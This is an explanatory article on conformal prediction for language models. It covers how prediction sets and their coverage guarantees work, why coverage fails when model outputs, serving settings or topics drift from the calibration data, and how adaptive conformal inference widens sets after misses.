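# Prediction set size and guaranteed coverage when a language model drifts from its calibration data

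## What is a prediction set, and what does its coverage guarantee promise?

Conformal prediction is a statistical technique that replaces a model's single prediction with a prediction set, a list of candidate outputs that contains the correct one at a rate the user chooses in advance. It assumes nothing about how the model works or how good it is, and little about the data. Vladimir Vovk and his co-authors set out the mathematics in a 2005 book. Researchers have since applied the technique to image classification, medical diagnosis and, more recently, large language models.

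A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, the complete list of tokens it can output. Tokens with a probability of 0.7 are not guaranteed to be correct 70% of the time, so conformal prediction checks the probabilities against calibration data, which are held-out cases with known correct outputs. The user sets the miscoverage level α, the error rate they will accept. For example, α = 0.1 means a coverage target of 90%.

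Coverage is the share of cases in which the prediction set contains the correct output. Set size, or width, is the number of candidates in the set, sometimes expressed as a share of the vocabulary. Coverage alone is of little use. Ulmer, Zerva and Martins (2024) point out in *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Language Generation with Nearest Neighbors* that anyone can reach it by returning the largest possible set. That set always contains the correct output but gives the user no information about which candidate it is.

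The promised coverage depends on new cases resembling the calibration data. When a model's outputs drift from that data, the usual way to restore coverage is to make the sets larger. How much larger depends on how the basic method works.

### From calibration scores to a set

Most applications use split conformal prediction, which keeps the calibration data apart from the data that trained the model. It needs a nonconformity score, a number for how badly a candidate fits the model's prediction, with higher values for a worse fit. The procedure, as Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe it, takes only a few lines of code:

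1. Run the model on n calibration cases and compute the score of the correct output in each.
2. Sort the n scores from lowest to highest.
3. Take the score of rank ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉ as the threshold, where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number.
4. For a new case, score every candidate and return all those at or below the threshold.

With 99 calibration cases and α = 0.1, the rank is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score. Calibration happens once, and the same threshold then applies to every new prompt, however easy or hard.

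The rank formula cannot produce a finite threshold when calibration data are very scarce. With eight cases and α = 0.1, the formula gives a rank of nine, but there are only eight scores. The method then sets the threshold to infinity and returns the full set every time, so coverage holds only because no possible answer is left out. Avoiding this requires at least (1−α)/α calibration cases, which is 9 at α = 0.1, 19 at α = 0.05 and 99 at α = 0.01.

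### Two nonconformity scores

The simplest score is one minus the probability the model gives the candidate. With this score, a threshold of 0.90 admits every candidate with a probability of at least 0.10. Papers often call this score LAC, for "least ambiguous set-valued classifiers".

Romano, Sesia and Candès (2020), in *Classification with Valid and Adaptive Coverage*, proposed a different score, and the resulting method goes by the name of adaptive prediction sets, or APS. It ranks the candidates from most to least probable and adds up the probabilities from the top down to the candidate in question. Take a vocabulary of only five tokens:

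| Token | Probability | One minus probability | Cumulative probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| C | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| D | 0.08 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| E | 0.05 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

Under the cumulative score, a threshold of 0.90 admits tokens A, B and C. Token D brings the total to 0.95, so it enters only when the threshold reaches 0.95. Raising the threshold from 0.90 to 1.00 expands the set from three tokens to all five in the vocabulary.

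Published versions of the cumulative score differ in small ways that can change the count by one. Under the plain rule, if a single token has a probability of 0.97 and the threshold is 0.90, the set is empty even though the model is highly confident. Angelopoulos and Bates avoid this by also including the candidate that takes the total past the threshold, so their version returns four tokens in the example at 0.90. Romano and colleagues use randomisation instead. *Optimal Conformal Prediction under Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) gives the score as the total probability of all higher-ranked candidates plus a random fraction u of the candidate's own probability. Token D then scores 0.87 + 0.08u, and it enters at a threshold of 0.90 whenever u is 0.375 or less. The random term makes it possible to hit the coverage target exactly, rather than only reach or exceed it.

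The two scores differ more on hard prompts. Suppose a model spreads its probability almost evenly over twenty tokens, about 0.05 each. Each token then has a probability score near 0.95, so a threshold of 0.90 excludes them all. With the same threshold, the cumulative score includes about eighteen. In practice, calibration gives each score its own threshold, so the two thresholds would not match like this. Romano and colleagues object to the probability score because it applies one probability cut-off both to prompts with an obvious answer and to prompts with many plausible ones.

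The simple score provably gives the smallest sets on average (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2024, *Benchmarking LLMs via Uncertainty Quantification*), but it covers hard cases too rarely and easy ones too often. The cumulative score spreads coverage more evenly but produces larger sets on average. *URAG* (2026), a benchmark for language models that retrieve documents before they answer, still uses both as its standard scores.

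### Why the guarantee holds for any model

The proof makes one assumption about the data: the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from a single distribution are exchangeable. Draws without replacement from a fixed pool are also exchangeable, although they are not independent (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024, *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*). Exchangeability fails if new cases are systematically harder than the calibration cases, or differ in some other way that affects their scores.

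A prediction set contains the correct output exactly when that output's score is at or below the threshold, which is the k-th smallest of the n calibration scores. We assume for simplicity that no two scores are equal. Because the order of the cases carries no information, the score of the new case's correct output is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to n+1 among all n+1 scores. The chance that it is at or below the threshold is therefore k/(n+1). With n = 99 and k = 90, that is 90/100, the 90% the user asked for.

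For other values of n, rounding raises coverage slightly above the target, by at most 1/(n+1). Ties between scores can only raise it further. The rank formula includes the "+1" because the new case counts as one of the group. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, leave it out, which makes little difference with plenty of data. At n = 100, their version gives coverage of 90/101, or 89.1%, while the corrected rank gives 91/101, or 90.1%.

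This argument does not depend on how good the model is. If a model regularly gives the correct output a low probability, it does so in the calibration cases as well, and the threshold is high enough to make up for it. The score function can also be poor, as long as nobody has tuned it on the calibration data. However, because the threshold is fixed in advance, it cannot make up for errors that begin only after calibration.

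### What the guarantee leaves open

The 90% is an average over all prompts, which statisticians call marginal coverage. It is not guaranteed for each prompt separately. Angelopoulos and Bates give an example with two groups of people, one making up 90% of cases and the other 10%. If the sets always contain the right answer for the large group and never for the small one, marginal coverage is exactly 90% and the guarantee holds.

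No refinement of the method closes this gap entirely. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) reviews proofs that coverage for every particular input is unattainable without further assumptions about the data. According to *Bayes with No Shame* (2026), the only exceptions are degenerate sets, such as the full set. The cumulative score makes coverage more even across prompts, and its inventors claim no more than that.

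The guarantee also averages over possible calibration sets. A user has only one, and its long-run coverage may be somewhat above or below the target. Angelopoulos and Bates show that, when the scores have no ties, this coverage exactly follows a Beta distribution with parameters n+1−l and l, where l is (n+1)α rounded down. For 99 cases at α = 0.1, the standard deviation is about three percentage points, so long-run coverage of 87% would not be unusual. With 1,000 cases, coverage is typically between 88% and 92%, and they recommend about that many cases for most purposes. Anyone monitoring a deployed model for drift has to allow for this spread before concluding that something has changed.

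The guarantee also does not limit the size of the set. Angelopoulos and colleagues note that a model with a bad fit leads to a large set, potentially an infinite one when the output is a number. If the scores are random noise, for example, every candidate has the same 90% chance of falling at or below the threshold, so the set is a random sample of about 90% of the vocabulary. For a model with 256,000 tokens, that is about 230,000 candidates, and the coverage guarantee still holds.

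### Tokens, multiple-choice answers and free text

The meaning of a set's size depends on what the candidates are. Multiple-choice questions are the easiest case because the list of candidates is short and one answer is correct. Kumar, Lu and colleagues (2023) reported an early test in *Conformal Prediction with Large Language Models for Multi-Choice Question Answering*. They took the probabilities that LLaMA-13B gave to the option letters A to D, rescaled them to sum to one, and calibrated the simple score separately on each of 16 subjects from MMLU, a collection of exam-style questions. Average coverage met the 90% target in every subject, but set size varied with difficulty. Formal logic and college chemistry had some of the largest sets, and marketing had small ones. Always returning a fixed number of the most likely options worked less well because coverage dropped sharply when that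 number was small.

Ye and colleagues repeated the exercise in 2024 with nine open models and model series on five tasks, each with 10,000 six-option questions. In their main comparison, of models with 6 to 14 billion parameters, the lowest coverage on any task was 89.56%, from Qwen-7B on document summarisation, and every model averaged above 90%. Some of the more accurate models had larger sets than less accurate ones, and larger models sometimes had larger sets than smaller models. A model that usually ranks the right option first can still have large sets if it divides its probability among several options. *Correctness Coverage Evaluation for Medical Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2025) found smaller average sets for larger Llama models than for the Qwen2.5 series.

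Some services return answers without their probabilities. For multiple-choice questions, *Conformal P-Value in Multiple-Choice Question Answering Tasks with Provable Risk Control* (2025) instead asks a model the same question repeatedly and computes the score from how often the model picks each option. The ranking and the threshold then work as before.

When the candidates are tokens, the list is still finite but very long. *Conformal Prediction Sets for Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (Kotla and Kotla, 2025) applied the cumulative score to Gemma-2B, a small open model with a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, using it to predict the first token of answers to reading-comprehension questions. Calibration at α = 0.1 gave a threshold of 0.9847. Coverage was 91.2%, and the sets averaged 847 tokens, with a median of 612. The hundred most likely tokens already held about 96% of the probability,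 so most of each set came from the last two or three percentage points, where each token adds very little. The average set was only a third of one percent of the vocabulary, but still far too long for a person to use. This is one preprint on one small model, but a long tail of tiny probabilities is a general risk with large vocabularies.

For token sets, researchers normally count the next token of a reference text as correct. Ulmer and colleagues gave their translation models the reference translation up to a given point and checked whether the set contained the next token, because coverage has no clear meaning when a model generates text freely. Under this definition, a set can be wide even when the model has little uncertainty about the facts. For the prompt "The capital of France is", a variant of Kotla and Kotla's method returned "Paris" along with "the", "a" and "located", all reasonable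 continuations.

Free-text answers are harder still, because nobody can list and score every possible answer. *Conformal Language Modeling* (Quach, Fisch and colleagues, 2023) calibrates the sampling process instead. The procedure draws one answer at a time and discards it if its estimated quality is too low or it is too similar to an answer already in the set. It stops when a confidence score for the whole set is high enough or it reaches its sample limit. The calibration data determine the thresholds for quality, similarity and confidence.

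The set should now contain at least one acceptable answer, as defined by a separate test. For a radiology report, the test might be agreement with an expert's findings. The user chooses an error rate ε and a risk δ that the calibration data were unlucky. With probability at least 1−δ over the draw of calibration data, the sets then contain an acceptable answer in at least a share 1−ε of new cases. This accounts for variation between calibration sets, which the basic guarantee averages over. The method does not always yield a usable procedure, because if no combination of cut-offs passes the statistical test, Quach and colleagues either decline the task or fall back on a trivial solution. Their proof also assumes that calibration prompts and new prompts come independently from the same distribution, a stronger condition than exchangeability.

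## Why does coverage fail when a language model's outputs drift?

The threshold stays fixed after calibration, so coverage depends on where the scores of later correct outputs fall relative to it. Drift is any change that moves those scores. It can happen when users ask about new topics, a developer updates the model, an operator changes its settings, or the model's own text enters the context for its next prediction.

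### Only the scores of the correct outputs count

Let F₀(t) be the share of correct outputs that scored t or less at calibration, and F₁(t) the same share after the outputs drift. With a threshold of q, coverage changes from F₀(q), which is about 90% at α = 0.1, to F₁(q). The coverage gap is F₀(q) − F₁(q). Prompts on an unfamiliar topic barely change coverage if their correct answers score much as the old ones did. But coverage can fall sharply, even if the model's top answers stay the same, when the scores of many correct outputs move from just below q to just above it.

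When the same cases run before and after a change, the coverage gap is the share of cases whose prediction sets lose the correct output minus the share whose sets gain it. The gap can therefore be zero even when many cases change. If 10% of cases lose the correct output and another 10% gain it, average coverage stays at 90%, but the errors now fall on different prompts.

Drift can also push coverage above the target. If correct outputs score lower than they did at calibration, more of them pass the threshold, and the sets are usually larger than the user's chosen error rate requires. *Wasserstein-regularized Conformal Prediction under General Distribution Shift* (2025) counts deviations in both directions as a coverage gap, because too little coverage makes sets unreliable and too much makes them large.

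The distance between the two score distributions limits how large the coverage gap can be. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) averages the gap over all values of α and bounds that average by the Wasserstein distance, which for single-number scores is the area between the curves F₀ and F₁. The bound is zero when nothing has shifted. It is less informative for a user with one fixed α, because a shift concentrated around the 90th percentile can reduce that user's coverage by many points while the average gap stays small.

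### Where the drift comes from

A change of topic alters the prompts but not the model. Kumar and colleagues, who tested LLaMA-13B on exam questions in 2023, also calibrated on one subject and measured coverage on another. With a threshold calibrated on high school computer science, coverage on business ethics was about 83%, against a target of 90%. Coverage was closer to the target for related subjects of similar difficulty, such as anatomy, clinical knowledge and high school biology. Some subjects had only about 100 questions, so chance may explain part of the seven-point gap. LLaMA-13B is now an old model, but later work on domain-shift-aware conformal prediction took up the same cross-subject problem.

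Updating a model changes its scores even when the prompts stay the same. *Continual Calibration* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2026) fine-tuned five small open models from the Pythia, Llama-3 and Mistral families on one task after another and kept the original thresholds. In the most extreme case, Llama-3 8B, coverage fell from 0.92 to 0.61 while accuracy stayed within three points of its starting value. Over seven sequences of classification and multiple-choice tasks, the models lost on average 20.6 points of coverage and 5.4 points of accuracy.

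After Pythia-1.4B was trained on movie-review sentiment, its coverage on MNLI, a task about whether one sentence follows from another, dropped from 0.87 to 0.34, while its accuracy moved by only two points. That contrast is weaker than it looks, because the model had little accuracy to lose. Its initial accuracy on MNLI was 0.30, no better than guessing among three labels. By the end of the sequence, coverage on MNLI had risen to 1.00, well above the target.

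For the same model, Shihab and colleagues found that the change in accuracy explained only 18% of the variance in coverage drift, so monitoring accuracy is a poor way to detect it. The largest vertical distance between F₀ and F₁ explained 89%. A high figure is expected because the coverage gap is the distance between those same curves at the threshold.

Model drift and data drift can occur together. An operator can separate them by running the old calibration cases through the updated model. Any coverage lost on those cases comes from the model, and the remaining gap comes from the new prompts. The two effects can add up or cancel out. The test needs no new labels, and the operator can use the fresh scores to set a new threshold. In a preprint by Shihab and colleagues, recalibrating after each update with 200 calibration cases per task cut the average coverage loss to about 1.5 points. They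 do not report set sizes, so it is unclear how much recalibration enlarged the prediction sets.

Serving settings can change the scores without any new training. Operators often quantize a model, storing its weights at lower numerical precision to save memory. They may also change the temperature, which controls how evenly the model spreads its probability over the candidates. Neither change alters the questions or their correct answers.

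Generated text can cause drift during use, because a context that the model has written itself, perhaps with mistakes, may not resemble calibration cases built on human-written reference text. Ulmer and colleagues respond by recalibrating at every step on the most similar stored cases. Drift can either lower or raise coverage. In *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, Hu and Su (2026) measured coverage of 74% against a 90% target when the context contained other models' wrong answers, and about 94% when it contained right ones.

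### A change of temperature in numbers

Before a language model assigns probabilities, it computes a raw number called a logit for each candidate. To turn logits into probabilities, the software divides each one by the temperature T, takes the exponential and rescales the results to sum to one:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Here zᵢ is the logit of candidate i. Three answers with logits 2, 1 and 0 come out as follows:

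| Answer | Logit | Probability at T = 2 | Probability at T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.51 | 0.87 |
| B | 1 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| C | 0 | 0.19 | 0.02 |

Suppose calibration at T = 2 produced the rule "include if probability is at least 0.18", which is a threshold of 0.82 on the simple score. The set then contains all three answers at T = 2 but only A at T = 0.5. The ranking is the same at both temperatures, so the model's accuracy does not change, but the smaller set misses the correct answer when it is B or C.

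Moving from a low temperature to a high one can cause errors too. Suppose calibration at T = 0.5 gave the rule "include if probability is at least 0.80". The set then contains A at T = 0.5 but is empty at T = 2, where A has a probability of only 0.51. With a much looser rule from the same low temperature, such as "at least 0.015", even unlikely candidates qualify at T = 2, and the sets become too large.

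Lowering the temperature always raises the probability of the top-ranked answer and lowers that of the bottom-ranked one. The effect on coverage therefore depends on where the model ranks the correct answers close to the threshold.

### What happens when serving settings change

In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) measured this kind of drift while holding the trained model and the task fixed. They tested eight small open models from the Qwen2.5, DeepSeek-R1-Distill, Gemma, Llama, Phi and Mistral families, released in 2024 and early 2025, with about 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. They ran each model in twelve configurations, combining three levels of precision (16-bit fp16, 8-bit int8 and 4-bit nf4) with four temperatures (0.5, 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0).

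All four benchmarks have a finite list of answers. CommonsenseQA contains everyday questions with five options, and MMLU-Pro contains difficult exam questions with up to ten. In DBPedia-14, the model sorts encyclopedia entries into 14 categories, and in MobileActions, it chooses actions on a phone. The main results use the simple probability score at α = 0.1 and are averages over three random splits of the data.

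Coverage failed most severely on MMLU-Pro with the models deployed at nf4 and a temperature of 0.5. The target was 0.90, and mean coverage over the eight models was 0.902 when calibration used that same configuration. When calibration used one of the other eleven configurations, coverage averaged 0.639, and with the worst choice for each model it averaged 0.508.

Averaged over the eight models, the prediction sets held 7.1 options with matched calibration and only 4.0 with mismatched calibration. Anyone who judged the system by set size would have thought it had become more precise, even though coverage had failed.

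Mixing calibration cases from all twelve configurations, which Doula and Mühlhäuser call pooled calibration, did not solve the problem. It guarantees coverage only on average over the mixture. On MMLU-Pro at nf4, pooled coverage averaged about 0.90 across the four deployment temperatures, close to the target, but it was 0.686 at the lowest temperature, 0.5. Overcoverage at the higher temperatures offset that shortfall in the average.

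With the temperature still at 0.5 and results averaged over all three precision levels, mismatched coverage on MMLU-Pro was 0.648, almost the same as before, so the failure did not depend on 4-bit weights. Doula and Mühlhäuser conclude that temperature and quantization can each cause the effect alone. The averages do not quite establish this, because the calibration configurations still differ in both temperature and precision, but they do show that deployment at a low temperature is risky at any of the three precision levels.

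Changing the nonconformity score did not remove the problem either. With the cumulative score and matched calibration on CommonsenseQA, prediction sets for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B averaged 4.1 of the five options and covered 98% of cases, well above the target. Mismatched calibration reduced coverage to 83% on average and 74% in the worst case. The larger sets offset part of the shift, but they were nearly useless even with matched calibration because they excluded only about one option on average.

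### Why the effect varied by dataset and model

Coverage fell less on the other benchmarks at nf4 and a temperature of 0.5. Mean coverage under mismatched calibration was 0.827 on CommonsenseQA and 0.863 on DBPedia-14, and on MobileActions it stayed within a percentage point of the target. Coverage also varied widely between models. On DBPedia-14, mismatched coverage ranged from 0.795 for Qwen2.5-3B to 0.946 for Qwen2.5-7B, so the same change left one model far below the target and another above it.

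Doula and Mühlhäuser offer no theory that predicts the size or direction of the effect. The temperature arithmetic and their set sizes suggest a partial explanation, which the two researchers did not test.

On a hard task, sets must include options far down the model's ranking to cover 90% of the correct answers. The correct answers near the threshold are then low-ranked, like C in the example. A lower temperature shrinks their probabilities, so a threshold from a higher temperature excludes them. MMLU-Pro fits this pattern, since even matched sets contained about seven options.

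On an easy task, the model nearly always ranks the correct answer first, and the cases near the threshold are correct top choices with relatively low probability. A lower temperature raises their probabilities, so a threshold set at a higher temperature becomes too lenient. Qwen2.5-7B fits this description on DBPedia-14. Its matched sets averaged 0.92 labels there, so some sets were empty and the rest rarely contained a second label.

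The same model's coverage was much too low when the temperature changed in the other direction. Averaged over all four deployment temperatures at nf4, its coverage under the worst calibration choice was 0.220, and the average set held 0.222 labels. Most sets must have been empty, as in the example where a rule calibrated at T = 0.5 rejects every answer at T = 2. The task was harder for Gemma-2-2B, which needed 3.5 labels per set with matched calibration. At T = 0.5, its coverage with mismatched calibration was 0.799, which is below the target, as expected from the explanation.

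The three-answer arithmetic does not apply exactly when labels have several tokens, because the audit then averages each label's log-probabilities over its tokens before comparing labels. This account also does not explain how quantization affects the scores. It is safer for an operator to assume that results from one model or dataset do not transfer to another.

### Two remedies and the size of their sets

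An operator who knows the deployment configuration can fix the problem by calibrating under it. Doula and Mühlhäuser also test two remedies for the harder case, in which the configuration behind each prediction is unknown.

The simpler one computes a separate threshold for each of the twelve configurations and always uses the largest. Raising a threshold can only add candidates to a set, so the set contains every candidate that the threshold for the configuration that produced the prediction would have admitted. Coverage is therefore at least 90% within each configuration, as long as the calibration cases for that configuration are exchangeable with the new case.

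The two-stage version tries to work out which configurations are plausible for each prediction:

1. Use half of the calibration data to compute a threshold for each configuration at an error rate of 5%.
2. For a new case, apply all twelve thresholds and record the sizes of the twelve resulting sets.
3. Give these sizes to a simple classifier, trained and calibrated on the other half of the data, which returns a list of plausible configurations. The list omits the true one at most 5% of the time.
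4. Return the prediction set for the largest threshold on that list.

The prediction set misses the correct answer only if the list omits the true configuration or the answer scores above the threshold for that configuration. Each error has a probability of at most 5%, so the probability of a miss is at most 10%. Unlike the largest-threshold method, the two-stage version guarantees this only on average over configurations, not for each one.

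The table gives average set sizes for the eight models at nf4 and a temperature of 0.5, with mean coverage in brackets. Both are calculated from Doula and Mühlhäuser's per-model results.

| Benchmark | Matched calibration | Mismatched calibration | Largest threshold | Two-stage version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 7.1 (90%) | 4.0 (64%) | 7.5 (92%) | 8.6 (97%) |
| CommonsenseQA | 2.0 (91%) | 1.4 (83%) | 2.1 (91%) | 3.2 (97%) |
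| DBPedia-14 | 1.6 (90%) | 1.3 (86%) | 2.0 (92%) | 3.3 (96%) |
| MobileActions | 1.0 (90%) | 1.0 (90%) | 1.1 (91%) | 1.2 (95%) |

On MMLU-Pro, the largest threshold nearly doubles the size of the mismatched sets, from 4.0 options to 7.5. Most of that increase would be necessary even if the operator knew the exact configuration, because reaching 90% coverage would still take 7.1 options. Protection against an unknown configuration adds only about 0.4.

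Whether the increase in set size stays small depends on the deployment temperature. On MMLU-Pro, low temperatures push the scores of low-ranked correct answers close to one, so the largest threshold probably usually comes from a temperature of 0.5. Models deployed at that temperature need a threshold of about that size, but at higher temperatures it is far too loose. Averaged over all four deployment temperatures at nf4, matched sets still contained 7.1 options, compared with 8.9 for the largest threshold and 9.2 for the two-stage version. Coverage with the largest threshold was about 98%, well above the level the user requested.

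A set of 9.2 options is almost the full set, since the questions have at most ten options and some have fewer. For two of the eight models, Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, the two-stage version covered almost every case on MMLU-Pro, but its sets had about 9.5 options and so excluded almost nothing. On DBPedia-14, Gemma-2-2B's sets grew from 3.5 labels with matched calibration to 6.0 with the largest threshold and 10.8 of the 14 with the two-stage version.

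The two-stage version was meant to avoid unnecessarily large sets by narrowing down the configurations, but its average sets were larger on all four benchmarks. One reason is that each of its thresholds allows an error rate of only 5%, because the other 5% is allotted to the list of configurations. Doula and Mühlhäuser present it as a reference for comparison and do not claim it is better.

Both remedies also need labelled calibration data from every configuration that might occur. They offer no guarantee for a temperature outside the tested grid, a newly fine-tuned model or a topic missing from the calibration data. Online methods such as adaptive conformal inference don't require the possible configurations to be known in advance, because they adjust to errors as they happen.

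## Why does adaptive conformal inference widen the set after misses?

Adaptive conformal inference (ACI) moves its threshold after every case instead of keeping the one from calibration. Gibbs and Candès proposed it in 2021 for data that arrive one case at a time and whose distribution may change in unknown ways. The user still chooses a miscoverage level α. The method computes its threshold from a second number, the working level α(t), and updates it as soon as the correct output for step t is available:

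α(t+1) = α(t) + γ(α − err(t))

Here err(t) is 1 if the prediction set missed the correct output and 0 otherwise. The step size γ controls how far the working level α(t) moves. The threshold at step t is high enough for a share 1 − α(t) of the calibration scores to fall at or below it, so a lower α(t) gives a higher threshold and a larger set.

Gibbs and Candès used γ = 0.005 in their experiments. With α = 0.1, a miss then lowers the working level by 0.0045 and a hit raises it by 0.0005. Nine hits undo one miss, so the level stays the same on average when one case in ten is a miss. If misses are more frequent, the level falls and the sets grow, and the reverse happens if they are rarer. The update uses only the hit or miss, so it works the same way whether the misses come from a new topic, a new temperature or a retrained model.

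### From a miss to a larger set

Suppose there are 1,000 calibration scores, the 900th smallest is 0.940, and the scores around it are 0.001 apart. Suppose also that every prompt gives the five-token probabilities used earlier to explain the cumulative score, where A, B and C together reach 0.87 and D brings the total to 0.95. Three misses followed by a hit have this effect:

| Step | Working level | Rank of the threshold | Threshold | Set | Result |
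|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1000 | 900 | 0.940 | A, B, C | Miss |
| 2 | 0.0955 | 905 | 0.945 | A, B, C | Miss |
| 3 | 0.0910 | 909 | 0.949 | A, B, C | Miss |
| 4 | 0.0865 | 914 | 0.954 | A, B, C, D | Hit |
| 5 | 0.0870 | 913 | 0.953 | A, B, C, D | |

The first two misses raise the threshold without changing the set, and the third adds D to it. After nine hits, including the one at step 4, the level returns to 0.0910 and D drops out again. The higher threshold applies to whatever prompt comes next, so a run of hard questions on one topic also enlarges the sets for easy questions that follow.

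Severe drift steadily lowers ACI's working level. At the 36% miss rate that Doula and Mühlhäuser measured on MMLU-Pro with mismatched calibration, the level would at first fall by an average of 0.0013 per answer. The fall would slow as the larger sets included more of the correct answers.

Gibbs and Candès tested the method on the daily volatility of share prices, with calibration scores from the most recent 1,250 trading days, so both the pool of scores and the working level adapted over time. They measured coverage over rolling windows of 500 trading days. ACI's coverage stayed as close to 90% as that of a random sequence with a 10% chance of a miss each day. With a fixed level, coverage moved well away from 90% for some stocks, including that of the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. They chose the four stocks in their main comparison because the fixed version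 clearly failed on them, but they report that ACI performed well on all 12 they examined.

### Why the average error returns to the target

The long-run guarantee holds without any assumption about the data, but it depends on two conventions for when the working level α(t) falls outside the range from zero to one. If α(t) is below zero, the method returns the full set, which cannot miss. If α(t) is above one, it returns an empty set, which always misses.

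The first step of the proof shows that the working level stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Each update moves the level by less than γ. When the level is below zero, the prediction set contains every possible answer, so the next result must be a hit, which raises the level. The level therefore never falls as low as −γ. Similarly, when the level is above one, the set is empty and the resulting miss lowers the level.

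The second step adds up all the updates from step 1 to step T:

α(T+1) = α(1) + γ × [Tα − (number of misses)]

Dividing by Tγ and rearranging gives the gap between the average error and the target:

(number of misses)/T − α = [α(1) − α(T+1)] / (Tγ)

Because α(T+1) must lie between −γ and 1 + γ, the size of this gap is at most

[max(α(1), 1 − α(1)) + γ] / (Tγ)

With α(1) = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, the bound is 0.905/5 = 0.181 after 1,000 steps and 0.018 after 10,000. The first figure would allow an error rate of 28%, but it is that loose because it also covers the case where the method makes too few errors and the level climbs towards one. The same equation limits undercoverage much more tightly. The level can fall by at most 0.105 from its starting point, and each miss above the target rate lowers it by a net 0.005, so the number of misses can exceed a tenth of the cases by at most 0.105/0.005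 = 21, however long the stream. The error rate is therefore at most 12.1% after 1,000 steps and 10.2% after 10,000.

Those 21 extra misses can all occur close together, because the guarantee covers only the average over the whole stream. *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (2026) distinguishes this guarantee from the stronger requirement that coverage be close to the target at each step. Bhatnagar, Wang and colleagues (2023) note in *Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* that returning the full set 90% of the time and an empty set 10% of the time meets the weaker requirement on any data, although such a method is useless.

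The working level in adaptive conformal inference (ACI) may swing between values far too low and far too high, so that average coverage is right only because the errors cancel. Bastani and colleagues first made this criticism in 2022, and Gibbs and Candès (2023) discuss it in *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts*. A user who sees a correct long-run average therefore also needs to check set sizes and coverage over shorter periods.

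### Why a cap on set size removes the guarantee

The proof assumes that the method can return the full set. Suppose an autocomplete tool never shows more than ten tokens. If the model ranks the correct token below tenth place, the set misses it however low the working level falls. A negative level no longer ensures a hit, so the level can keep falling, and if the correct token always ranks below tenth, the error rate is 100%. The tool reaches 90% coverage only if the model ranks the correct token in its top ten at least 90% of the time, and ACI doesn't change the model's ranking.

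Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani (2023), in *Conformal PID Control for Time Series Prediction*, tested a milder restriction. When the output is a number, ACI's full set is an interval of infinite width. They clipped ACI's threshold to the largest score seen so far, which keeps every interval finite but, as they point out, removes the coverage guarantee. In two sets of forecasts of Amazon's share price, each with four forecasting models, clipping did little damage to average coverage, which was between 88% and 90%. But the longest run of consecutive misses was 21, compared with nine for a method that moves the threshold directly. Clipped ACI's intervals were also wider on average than that method's in all eight comparisons, by between 1% and 63%.

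A language model's full set is finite but may contain 256,000 tokens. If a developer shows a shorter list instead, that caps the set, and the guarantee can fail even if no cap appears in the code that computes the threshold.

### Choosing the step size

A larger step size lets ACI react sooner but makes the sets less stable. The table shows both effects for α = 0.1 and a starting level of 0.1.

| Step size γ | Fall in level after a miss | Misses in a row before a full set | Bound on the error gap after 1,000 steps |
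|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0009 | 112 | 0.901 |
| 0.005 | 0.0045 | 23 | 0.181 |
| 0.05 | 0.045 | 3 | 0.019 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 2 | 0.010 |

The largest step size gives the best bound, but with it two chance misses are enough to produce a full set, even without drift. The level then recovers slowly, and the process can repeat.

Angelopoulos and colleagues observed this on Amazon's share price from 2006 to 2014. At γ = 0.005, ACI's coverage oscillated noticeably around 90%. At γ = 0.1, coverage stayed very close to the target throughout, but ACI achieved this by often returning infinite intervals.

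We can estimate the speed of adjustment by replacing the random hit or miss with the expected error in the update that Gibbs and Candès analysed in 2021. If there is one ideal working level and the error rate rises one for one with the level, each step closes a fraction γ of the remaining distance. Closing half of it takes about 140 answers at γ = 0.005 and about 14 at γ = 0.05. A system that answers thousands of questions an hour can use the smaller value, but one that receives a few graded answers a day would take months to adjust at that value.

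The best step size, γ, depends on how quickly the ideal level changes. Gibbs and Candès's theory favours a γ proportional to the square root of the change in that level from one step to the next. Nobody knows the size of that change in advance, and it may vary over time, for example when a model update ends a long quiet period.

### Later methods and the width of their intervals

In their 2023 paper, Gibbs and Candès avoid choosing one step size by running eight copies of ACI in parallel, with γ doubling from 0.001 to 0.128. One label is enough to update all eight, since it shows whether each copy's set would have contained the correct output. The method then averages the eight working levels, giving more weight to copies with lower recent pinball loss. This loss depends on the distance between a copy's working level and the highest level at which the set would still have contained the correct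 output. At α = 0.1, the loss is 0.9 times that distance if the copy's level is too high, which makes the set miss the correct output, and only 0.1 times the distance if the level is too low, which makes the set larger than necessary.

Weighting recent cases more heavily helped in simulations with sudden jumps, where an earlier tuning method was slow to change its step size. With no drift, the tuned version did slightly worse than competing methods because it never stopped making small adjustments. The tuned version also loses some of ACI's long-run guarantee, since with constant tuning parameters the average error can settle slightly above or below α. Gibbs and Candès found this difference too small to matter in their examples.

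SAOCP, a method from Bhatnagar and colleagues, goes further in discounting old data. It starts a new learner at every step and drops each one after a set lifetime. Short-lived learners reflect only the latest conditions, while longer-lived ones are more stable. The method aims for low pinball loss over every stretch of the stream, whatever its length, which rules out alternating between full and empty sets. The learners also adjust the threshold itself, whereas ACI adjusts a rank among past scores.

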